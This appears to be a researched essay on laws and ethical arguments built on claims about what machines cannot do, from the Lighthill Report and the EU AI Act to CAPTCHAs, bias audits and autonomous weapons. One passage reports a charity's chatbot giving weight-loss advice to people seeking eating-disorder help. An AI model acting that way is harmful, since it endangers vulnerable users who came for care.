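Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician Sir James Lighthill to survey artificial intelligence as an outsider. He finished in July 1972 after about two months of study, and the council published his survey with comments by four other academics as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973).

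Lighthill approved of research on automating particular jobs and on using computers to model the brain. He thought little of the work meant to join the two, which he called building robots, though it included programs that solved puzzles or conversed. His main reason was the combinatorial explosion. As a program's knowledge grows, the number of ways to combine its items grows so fast that a quicker computer hardly helps. He argued that programs succeeded only when people had put in detailed knowledge of one narrow problem. For translation he relied on ALPAC, and said later work had not undermined its conclusion.

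He refused to speculate beyond the end of the century, and most of his predictions covered the next 25 years, so they are fairly easy to check.

| Lighthill in 1972 | By 1997 |
|---|---|
| Most who had studied the work thought it unrealistic to expect, this century, general systems that learn and handle a large body of knowledge | Right |
| Recognising handwritten characters "appears completely out of reach" | Overtaken: American banks used neural networks to read cheques |
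| Machines recognise speech only within a very limited vocabulary | Overtaken: shops sold programs that took ordinary dictation |
| Chess masters easily beat the best programs | Overtaken: Deep Blue beat the world champion |
| The field will split into specialities tied to their applications | Partly right |

Lighthill was right about general systems, and right to distrust the scientists who had written to him that a machine with all-purpose, human-scale intelligence was possible in the 1980s. He did worse on particular tasks, where he mostly described the state of the art in 1972 and gave little sign that it might soon change.

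Lighthill's claims about machines were only part of the reason for his report's conclusions. Agar (2020), drawing partly on Lighthill's papers, argues in *What is science for?* that he had believed throughout his career that the best research stays close to practical problems, and that the council steered him before he began the report. Bushell (2025), in *Brain boxes*, adds that the main research groups wanted expensive American computers and that the council was worried about the cost. Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at Sussex, objected in his published reply that it was worthwhile in itself to find out what mechanisms can produce intelligent behaviour. Lighthill could still have preferred practical research if robots had been making good progress, but cutting robot research would have been much harder to defend.

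Lighthill made no costed recommendations in his report. Even so, according to Bushell, funding for basic AI research in Britain soon dried up. An overview published with the online text of the report describes a loss of confidence that lasted almost a decade, until a review meeting in September 1982 led to a new national programme. Some of the trouble at Edinburgh, the largest centre, came from quarrels over administration and access to computers that had begun before the report. In 1982 Lighthill claimed that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh because it let the university sideline Donald Michie, who had led the work there. Michie complained for years that Lighthill was unqualified and had been too hasty.

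The report's effect on neural networks is harder to judge. Lighthill classed them as models of the brain, a field he supported, and saw some value in theoretical work on how they might learn. Today's general systems grew out of neural network research rather than the robots and puzzle-solving programs he criticised. But Geoffrey Hinton, then a doctoral student at Edinburgh, struggled to find funding in Britain after his doctorate and did much of his work on neural networks in the United States and Canada.

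### A law about systems with one purpose

The European Commission's draft AI Act, proposed in April 2021, sorted systems by "intended purpose", the use specified by the maker. A program that ranked job applicants or marked exams would count as high-risk, and its maker would have to test and document it. The Commission said it wanted a definition "as technology neutral and future proof as possible".

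The Commission took the idea of an intended purpose from existing European product-safety law, where it works well for a lift or a heart monitor. But the draft had no place for a model that could rank applicants, mark exams and write software, depending on what a user asked. Leaving out such a model did not require anyone in the Commission to believe it was impossible, but the draft already fitted the technology poorly, because OpenAI had released GPT-3 ten months earlier.

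Here the assumption did shape the decision, since the draft's main obligations depended on it. Governments noticed the problem before ChatGPT appeared. In November 2021 a compromise text exempted general-purpose systems from the rules unless they were put to a regulated use. By December 2022 the member states had reversed this and wanted some obligations on the systems themselves, and in 2023 the European Parliament added its own rules for the underlying models. The final Act, which came into force in August 2024, keeps the rules based on purpose and adds separate duties for makers of general-purpose models. The Commission's mistake did less harm than it might have because legislators had three years to correct the draft before it became law.

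### Von der Leyen's two dates

In a May 2025 speech about the European Union's next long-term budget, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that when governments negotiated the current one, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". The Commission now expected it "already next year", she said (von der Leyen 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*).

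Her complaint was that negotiators had assigned 90% of the money in advance and left less than 4% for flexible use, not that a wrong forecast had shaped a budget of more than a trillion euros. *Next EU budget must be more flexible, have new revenues* (Strupczewski, 2025) reports that farmers and regions together received two-thirds of EU spending. No forecast about AI would have changed that much. She also gave floods, the pandemic and the war in Ukraine as reasons for flexibility. Her argument is almost as strong without the two dates, so the claim about 2050 did not drive the decision.

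Scientists objected more to the new date than to the old one. In November 2025, MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025) reported an open letter published by the Irish Council for Civil Liberties. The signatories asked the Commission President to retract the remark and, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*, to seek impartial scientific evidence. The Commission had disclosed, after a long process, that she relied on statements by the heads of Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI. The letter, reproduced in *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), called these "marketing statements". A week later more than 200 people had signed, and Shrishak and Birhane (2025), in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course*, accused the Commission of relying on American executives' views.

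The letter was right that people who sell a product are a poor source for forecasts about it, but the forecast has held up better than the letter suggested. In 2026 models settled mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, which is a demanding kind of human reasoning, although no machine can yet reason its way around an unfamiliar kitchen. The old date was defensible too. In 2022 AI researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2060, and "approaching human reasoning" is a lower bar.

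### Biological attacks

In January 2024 RAND reported an experiment on whether language models helped people plan a biological attack. Teams with a model did not produce significantly more viable plans than teams with only the internet. RAND concluded that models could not usefully help with such planning at the time, and advised monitoring later ones. OpenAI published a test of GPT-4 the same month and found at most a mild benefit, too small to distinguish from chance.

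Both groups had tested the models of 2023 and said so. A null result in a small experiment is also weak evidence of no effect, because the experiment could easily miss a modest one. No government seems to have repealed a safeguard because of the RAND study, but it was a convenient citation for anyone who thought the danger was imaginary.

Developers changed their position in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that May with stricter protections, saying it could no longer rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with basic technical training. OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent in July, though it had no definitive evidence of such help. In June two RAND researchers argued that earlier assessments had underestimated the risk, partly by assuming that the necessary skills could not be put into words. In July the American government's AI Action Plan called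 for evaluating frontier systems for such dangers. The *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, which an international panel of experts wrote for governments, noted that several companies had added safeguards because their tests could not rule out such help.

That is a change in the burden of proof as much as in the evidence. The same month, researchers published a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory work with or without the models of mid-2025. Completion rates did not differ significantly between the two groups. The precautions may still be justified, because stronger models have come out since and being wrong could do very great harm. But the trial does show that "we cannot rule it out" is a much weaker statement than "it helps", and officials should not quote the first as if it were the second.

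### Everyday rules

Many websites have relied on the claim that programs cannot solve certain puzzles. These puzzles, called CAPTCHAs, ask visitors to do things such as read distorted letters, and are meant to keep programs out. When Luis von Ahn and his colleagues described the idea in 2003, they pointed out that either outcome would be useful. If no program could pass, the site was safe, and if one did, somebody had solved a hard problem in AI. In 2014 Google reported that its software read the hardest distorted text with 99.8% accuracy. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, found in 2023 that programs were generally faster and more accurate than people at the common kinds of CAPTCHA. Many sites have since moved to judging visitors by their behaviour and devices. The puzzles still in use now mostly delay people, and blind users may be unable to solve them at all.

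Survey researchers have relied on a similar assumption. They insert questions that a careless person or a simple program will get wrong, and discard the answers of anyone who fails. In November 2025 Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, reported that an AI system had passed 99.8% of 6,000 such checks. A survey company can still verify its respondents' identities, but passing the checks no longer shows that a person answered.

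Teachers tried to set coursework that AI could not do. Researchers at the University of Reading submitted answers from GPT-4, a 2023 model, to their own university's take-home psychology exams under the names of invented students. Markers failed to flag 94% of the AI answers, which on average scored higher than real students' answers, though not in a final-year module. The usual alternative is software that claims to detect AI writing, but Stanford researchers found in 2023 that seven such detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61% of English essays by non-native speakers.

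The University of Sydney supervises some assessments and lets students use AI in the rest. This policy works however good the models become, because the university no longer has to guess what they cannot write.

Careers advice still depends on guesses about what machines cannot do. ABC News' *The skills people still perform better than AI, according to workplace experts* (2026) reports advice to cultivate "durable" skills such as empathy, critical thinking and ethical judgement. Maria Flynn, head of the American nonprofit Jobs for the Future, says the most distinctly human skills are the most resistant to displacement.

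That advice mixes two predictions. The first is that machines will do these things badly, and the experiments in which people rated AI replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis workers already count against it. The second is that people will want a person anyway. Marco Iansiti, a Harvard professor, expressed that preference when he said he would not have let a robot replace the nurse who cared for him in hospital. The second prediction is the better reason for the advice because a better model would not refute it, though customers' preferences can change too. Colleen Adler of the consulting firm Gartner was more careful, saying that AI's tone does not yet mimic human connection but that this could change.

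### When the system did not work

Officials have also lost money and hurt people by believing a machine could do something it could not. Between 2013 and 2015 the state of Michigan used software to find fraud in unemployment claims, and for much of that time no person checked its decisions. The state later reviewed more than 22,000 of these decisions and found that 93% were wrong. People had lost benefits and wages, and some went bankrupt, before the state began to repay them.

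Hospitals have made comparable mistakes. The MD Anderson Cancer Center, a public hospital in Texas, spent about $62 million on a project to advise cancer doctors with IBM's Watson, and by the time of a 2016 audit it had not used the system to treat patients. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a program from the records company Epic that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan found that it had missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Doctors had recognised many of the patients it missed, so the study does not show how many the program harmed. But its alerts could have helped only a few, since only 7% of patients with sepsis were both flagged by the program and not given antibiotics in time.

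In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association in the United States took down a chatbot after it gave people advice on losing weight. The association was about to close its staffed helpline at the time.

A sceptic who had insisted on independent tests would have prevented much of this. Sceptics' mistakes are harder to count, because nobody can identify the translation program or laboratory that a funding cut prevented. Excessive optimism and excessive scepticism also encourage each other. ALPAC's members were reacting partly to a 1954 demonstration that they called deceptively encouraging, and Lighthill was reacting partly to failed predictions.

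### Rules that can outlast their premise

One remedy is to schedule reviews of policies based on such claims. The AI Act requires the Commission to consider every year whether the lists of high-risk and prohibited uses need changing. A committee reviewing ALPAC's conclusion in 1971 would probably have agreed with it. But by 1977 the Canadian government was using a program to translate weather forecasts, and a committee meeting then would have had to explain why machines could now translate one narrow kind of text.

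Busy officials can review a rule and renew it without looking at the evidence, and the published evidence they do consult may describe models that are a year or more old. Companies also find it harder to plan if the rules may change. A review works better when the original document states what finding would change its authors' minds, which neither ALPAC nor Lighthill did.

A rule with a measured threshold applies when some number passes a limit, whatever the year. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model falls under extra duties by default if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. That number is easy to check but only roughly indicates what the model can do. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a model trained two years later needs only an eighth of the computation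 to match an older one, so a capable model can fall below the limit. The European Commission may adjust the limit without a new law.

Testing ability directly avoids this problem, but it is hard to draw out everything a model can do. A company that puts little effort into testing its model will get a reassuring score. A rule that applies whenever tests "cannot rule out" a danger may cover almost everything, since tests can rule out very little.

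New York City requires employers who use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit, which is valid for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether a year is too long. Language models from five providers read a startup's pitch and decided whether to invest and how much, while Facchini varied the founder's name and university. He repeated the test three times over 13 months.

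The first audit tested four models in September 2025. A year later, the providers had retired two of them and withdrawn a third from the route that the audit used. The fourth still had the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. The replacements for the other models also favoured these founders, by different amounts. The audit was therefore still right about the direction of the bias but no longer right about its size, and nothing in the models' replies showed that it was out of date.

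Facchini therefore recommends a new audit whenever the model changes, rather than on a fixed schedule. Providers would have to announce changes and state in every reply which version produced it. They now promise between zero and six months' notice, and in both cases that could be checked they gave less than promised. Auditors could also test a whole class of models, because a bias shared by the whole class will probably survive the next replacement.

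These audits would cost more, and small employers might struggle to pay for one every time a supplier changes something minor. They would also depend on the supplier's honesty about what counts as a change. An employer that runs a downloaded model on its own computers avoids most of these problems, since nobody else can alter the model, but it may keep using an old model to avoid another audit.

A few rules, such as Sydney's, don't depend on any assumption about what machines can do. But supervised exams take up staff time, are hard on students who work badly under pressure, and cannot easily measure whether someone can complete a long piece of research.

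## What happens to an ethical argument when its claim about machines fails?

When a law rests on a mistaken claim about machines, officials can amend it. Ethical arguments often rest on similar claims, and many of them have the same form:

1. Machines cannot do X.
2. Whoever fills a certain role must be able to do X.
3. Therefore machines must not fill that role.

Someone might argue that machines should not be judges because judges must be able to show mercy and machines cannot. If machines turn out to be able to show mercy, this argument no longer gives any reason to keep them from being judges. The conclusion may still be right for other reasons. Even if machines cannot show mercy, someone can reject the argument by denying that judges must be able to show it.

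People have made all these moves in the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once activated.

### Telling fighters from civilians

The law of war requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians. In *Killing Made Easy* (2012), Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, wrote that humans "understand one another in a way that machines cannot". The campaign group Human Rights Watch quoted him in *Losing Humanity* (2012), where it argued that telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter requires understanding the person's intentions, "something a robot could not do". In one example, a mother runs towards a soldier, shouting at her children to stop playing with toy guns. A human soldier could recognise the mother's fear and the children's game, but a robot might see two armed people and a third charging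 at it. The group called for a ban on weapons that work without human control.

Sharkey (2012) gave more detailed reasons. He thought robots had inadequate sensors and no common sense about what happens on a battlefield. He also pointed out that nobody could write a definition of a civilian in computer code, because the law defines civilians roughly as everyone who isn't a combatant. He suspected matching human judgement here might be beyond any computer.

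Sharkey's point about the definition of a civilian has the same weakness as Yehoshua Bar-Hillel's argument about translation, since a neural network can learn a category from examples without anyone defining it. But somebody still has to label the examples, and in a war where fighters wear ordinary clothes, an army often doesn't know which of the dead were civilians. A network trained on the army's records would learn the army's mistakes. Militaries rarely publish tests under such conditions, so it is hard to say how much of Sharkey's claim still holds.

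Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, replied in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013) that it might eventually be possible to build robots that harm fewer civilians than human soldiers do. A robot does not need to shoot first to save its own life, and it does not take revenge. He thought a ban was premature and wanted armies to introduce such robots slowly and under tight restrictions.

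Arkin and his opponents both wanted to protect civilians. He compared robots with real soldiers, who sometimes commit atrocities, while Human Rights Watch's example had a soldier who understands the mother. If protecting civilians is the only reason for a ban, that same reason would favor using a robot that protected them better than soldiers do. Arkin's case depends just as much on what robots can do, because if they never do better than soldiers, he has no reason to let armies have them.

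In a 2024 submission to the United Nations, the United States argued that a weapon doesn't need to be able to tell fighters from civilians. The law of war binds people, it argued, so the commander must make that distinction and the weapon doesn't have to make legal judgements. A commander who relies on the weapon must do so in good faith, considering how well it should perform and what the alternatives are. The United States added that the law may encourage such weapons when they are more precise, and that a ban could leave armies using cruder ones.

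This is convincing for a missile that homes in on a ship the commander has chosen. It is less convincing for a weapon that searches a city for hours, because the commander does not know whom it will meet. The weapon has to sort the people it finds, and its ability to do so matters regardless of whom the law binds.

### The argument from dignity

Another argument doesn't depend on how accurate the weapon is. In *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), Human Rights Watch wrote that even an error-free weapon would violate human dignity, because dignity concerns how someone reaches the decision to kill as well as who dies. It quoted Christof Heyns, a United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, who argued in 2013 that a human being should make that decision and bear responsibility for each life. Human Rights Watch reasoned that a machine cannot value a life, has no compassion to restrain it, and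 reduces people to data.

Of these objections to autonomous weapons, only the last, that they treat people as data, is clearly independent of what machines can do. A weapon that selects people by their heat or shape does this however good its aim. If valuing a life requires an inner sense of loss, we can't test whether a machine does it, just as we couldn't test whether a machine had met Geoffrey Jefferson's demand for a sonnet written from felt emotion. Compassion is partly testable. We can't see whether a weapon feels pity, but we could see whether it holds fire when the law would allow it to shoot. Human Rights Watch doubts that anyone could program or train a machine to do even this, but that is another claim about capability and could prove false.

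The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey opposes autonomous weapons but thought it risky for campaigners to rely on dignity alone. She objected in 2019 that other weapons also threaten dignity. A landmine, for example, kills people about whom nobody made a decision. Someone who accepts the dignity argument can condemn landmines for the same reason. But this shows that the argument is about the absence of a human decision, so it applies to a pressure plate as much as to a robot.

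The table lists the main objections and what would happen to each if the weapons became as good as soldiers at choosing targets.

| Objection | If the weapons matched soldiers |
|---|---|
| They cannot tell fighters from civilians | Fails, and may become an argument for using them |
| They lack compassion | Fails for restraint, untestable for feeling |
| They reduce people to data | Unchanged |
| Courts cannot hold anyone responsible for what an unpredictable machine does | Weaker if the weapons also became predictable, otherwise unchanged |
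| Rulers could use them to frighten protesters | Stronger |

The objection about protesters comes from the philosopher Peter Asaro, whom Human Rights Watch quotes. He thinks tyrants could stay in power merely by threatening automated violence. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on a crowd, and a ruler with reliable machines would not need those soldiers.

### How campaigners and states argue now

Human Rights Watch has become more cautious in its claims about what machines cannot do. In 2012 it wrote that a robot "could not" understand intentions. In 2025 it mostly wrote that such understanding "seems unlikely", and in one place that a weapon might misread a threat "at least at this point". It still makes a few flat claims, for example that autonomous weapons could not mediate in a standoff. That claim looks vulnerable because people have rated AI's comforting replies highly, though calming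 an armed man is harder than replying to a written story.

The cautious wording is more accurate, but "unlikely" is a weaker basis for a permanent ban, so the case for one now depends more on the dignity argument. Campaigners were already making that argument in 2012, so they didn't invent it to rescue a failing claim. *Losing Humanity* argued that year that such weapons would probably offend the public conscience, which the law of war protects. Gubrud (2012), in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, proposed "machines shall not decide to kill" as the core of a treaty, and said he had first suggested it two years earlier.

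By 2026 the leading advocates of a treaty on autonomous weapons were arguing mostly about control. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), objected that users of these weapons probably won't know whom the weapons will strike, or when and where. It wanted to prohibit unpredictable weapons and those that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (The Irish Times, 2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called the targeting of humans by machines "a moral red line" in a joint statement with the ICRC's president.

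The ICRC answered claims about precision by pointing to recent wars, where advanced technology had brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". This is good evidence that armies with precise weapons don't necessarily spare civilians, but weak evidence about what the weapons can do. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) reports that Israeli officers in Gaza often spent about twenty seconds approving each target suggested by a system called Lavender. The rules reportedly allowed up to 20 civilian deaths for one low-ranking fighter, and a more accurate system would not have changed that. The United States conceded in its own submission that an operator who approves strikes by reflex exercises little judgement.

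Whether the argument is about capability or control affects the wording of a treaty. Diplomats in Geneva were negotiating a draft, the *Rolling Text* (2025), that would prohibit weapons "incapable of being used in compliance" with the law of war. Such a rule would cover fewer weapons as the technology improved. That would be appropriate if the only aim were to protect civilians, but it would not satisfy anyone who objects to machines killing people at all. In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch complained that the draft's prohibitions largely repeated existing law. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), the coalition Stop Killer Robots warned that the focus on legal compliance risked playing down the importance of human control, and called for a ban on all autonomous weapons that target people.

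The UN Human Rights Committee has written one rule about autonomous weapons that better machines could satisfy and one that they could not. In 2019 it advised states not to develop such weapons unless they could establish that using them respects the right to life. In 2020 it wrote that police must never use fully autonomous weapons against people at an assembly.

The talks in Geneva ended in November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the conference decides by consensus, so opposition from states including the United States and Russia was enough to block the mandate. The delegates agreed to spend two more years drafting and then decide whether the text should be binding. Russia argued that existing law already covers the weapons, and the United States preferred voluntary rules.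 Neither position depends on machines being able to recognise civilians, so the weakness of the 2012 claim doesn't seem to be why campaigners failed to get a treaty.

### Judges and carers

Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the ELIZA program, used the same form of argument about judges and psychiatrists in 1976. Since nobody knew how to make computers wise, he wrote, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". The word "now" limits this claim to its time. But he also had an argument that did not depend on the claim. He accepted that computers could make judicial decisions, even correct ones, but held that they would do so on grounds no human being should accept.

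In December 2023, the judiciary of England and Wales issued guidance advising judges against using chatbots for legal analysis because "the current public AI chatbots do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". That was fair at the time, when chatbots often invented cases, but it is doubtful for the best models of 2026. The claim covered only "current" and "public" chatbots, so it did not rule out better ones. Under the guidance, judges are also personally responsible for anything produced in their name, so they still have reason to check a chatbot's work, however good the chatbot is.

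People can also disagree about what judging requires. In 2025 Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model followed precedent and was not swayed by how sympathetic the defendant seemed, whereas sympathy had influenced the judges more than precedent had. Whether this counts for or against the model depends on whether a judge should apply the law strictly or show mercy, which further tests of the model cannot settle.

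Machines' success at finding comforting words does not refute the argument that a sick patient deserves attention from somebody who actually cares, because that argument never depended on machines being unable to find such words.

### Does it help to stress what machines cannot do?

People worried about a harmful system may be tempted to emphasise its limits in the hope that nobody will use it. Bowman calls this strategic underclaiming and warns that it can backfire. Suppose an employer sorts job applications with a program that saves her time and finds good staff. A researcher tells her that the program does not understand language, but she can see that it works for her, so she stops trusting him. When he then warns her that it rejects qualified women, she is less likely to listen, even if he is right. Her own experience will not correct her, because the applicants suffer the harm.

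Bowman argues this but does not report an experiment on how employers respond. The argument is plausible, but the effect depends on what the operator can see. An employer finds out how the people she hired turn out but learns nothing about those the program rejected, so she may be wrong to think the program works.

The opposite mistake is to assume that a system works and discuss only whether it is ethical to use it. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, wrote that AI systems in use "often do not work", and that scholars, journalists and policymakers often skip the question of whether they do. The point applies to the Michigan software that wrongly accused people of unemployment fraud. A committee debating whether a machine should have the power to accuse people would have been accepting the seller's description of a machine that could not do the job, when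 the most urgent thing to tell the state was that the accusations were false.

Raji and colleagues sorted the failures of AI systems into types, and the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reused their classification. Some systems have engineering faults, some break down after release, and some do less than their sellers claim. Others attempt an impossible task, such as identifying criminals from their faces. The claim that machines cannot do this is more likely to last than most "cannot" claims, because it rests on the argument that a face does not contain the information, which a larger network could not supply.

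Bowman's position is compatible with that of Raji's group. Bowman objects to misleading claims about what systems can do, and Raji's group asks whether a particular system does its job. Evidence that a program missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis is a strong reason to stop using the program, and a doctor can check that evidence. The claim that machines cannot understand illness is easier to dismiss after the program gets one diagnosis right.

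### Do such premises distort ethics guidelines?

Ethics guidelines that wrongly assume machines cannot do something might neglect the dangers of machines that can. The best-known reviews of guidelines don't measure how often guidelines make this mistake. In 2019 Anna Jobin and colleagues counted the principles in 84 documents on AI ethics and found transparency in 73 and fairness in 68. A principle such as transparency makes sense for both weak and strong systems, so these counts don't show how many documents rely on a claim about what machines cannot do.

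To learn how a failed claim about machines affects an ethical argument, researchers would have to identify each recommendation that a guideline justifies by a limit of machines, check whether the limit was real at the time, and ask whether the recommendation would survive without it. If their claims about machines failed, the English judicial guidance would lose one reason for one piece of advice, and *Losing Humanity* would lose its main reason for a ban but keep its appeal to public conscience. Neither failure would undermine the whole framework.

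The researchers should also count the opposite error of overestimating humans. A guideline that requires a human to approve every decision depends on that person catching the machine's mistakes, and an officer with twenty seconds per target probably can't.
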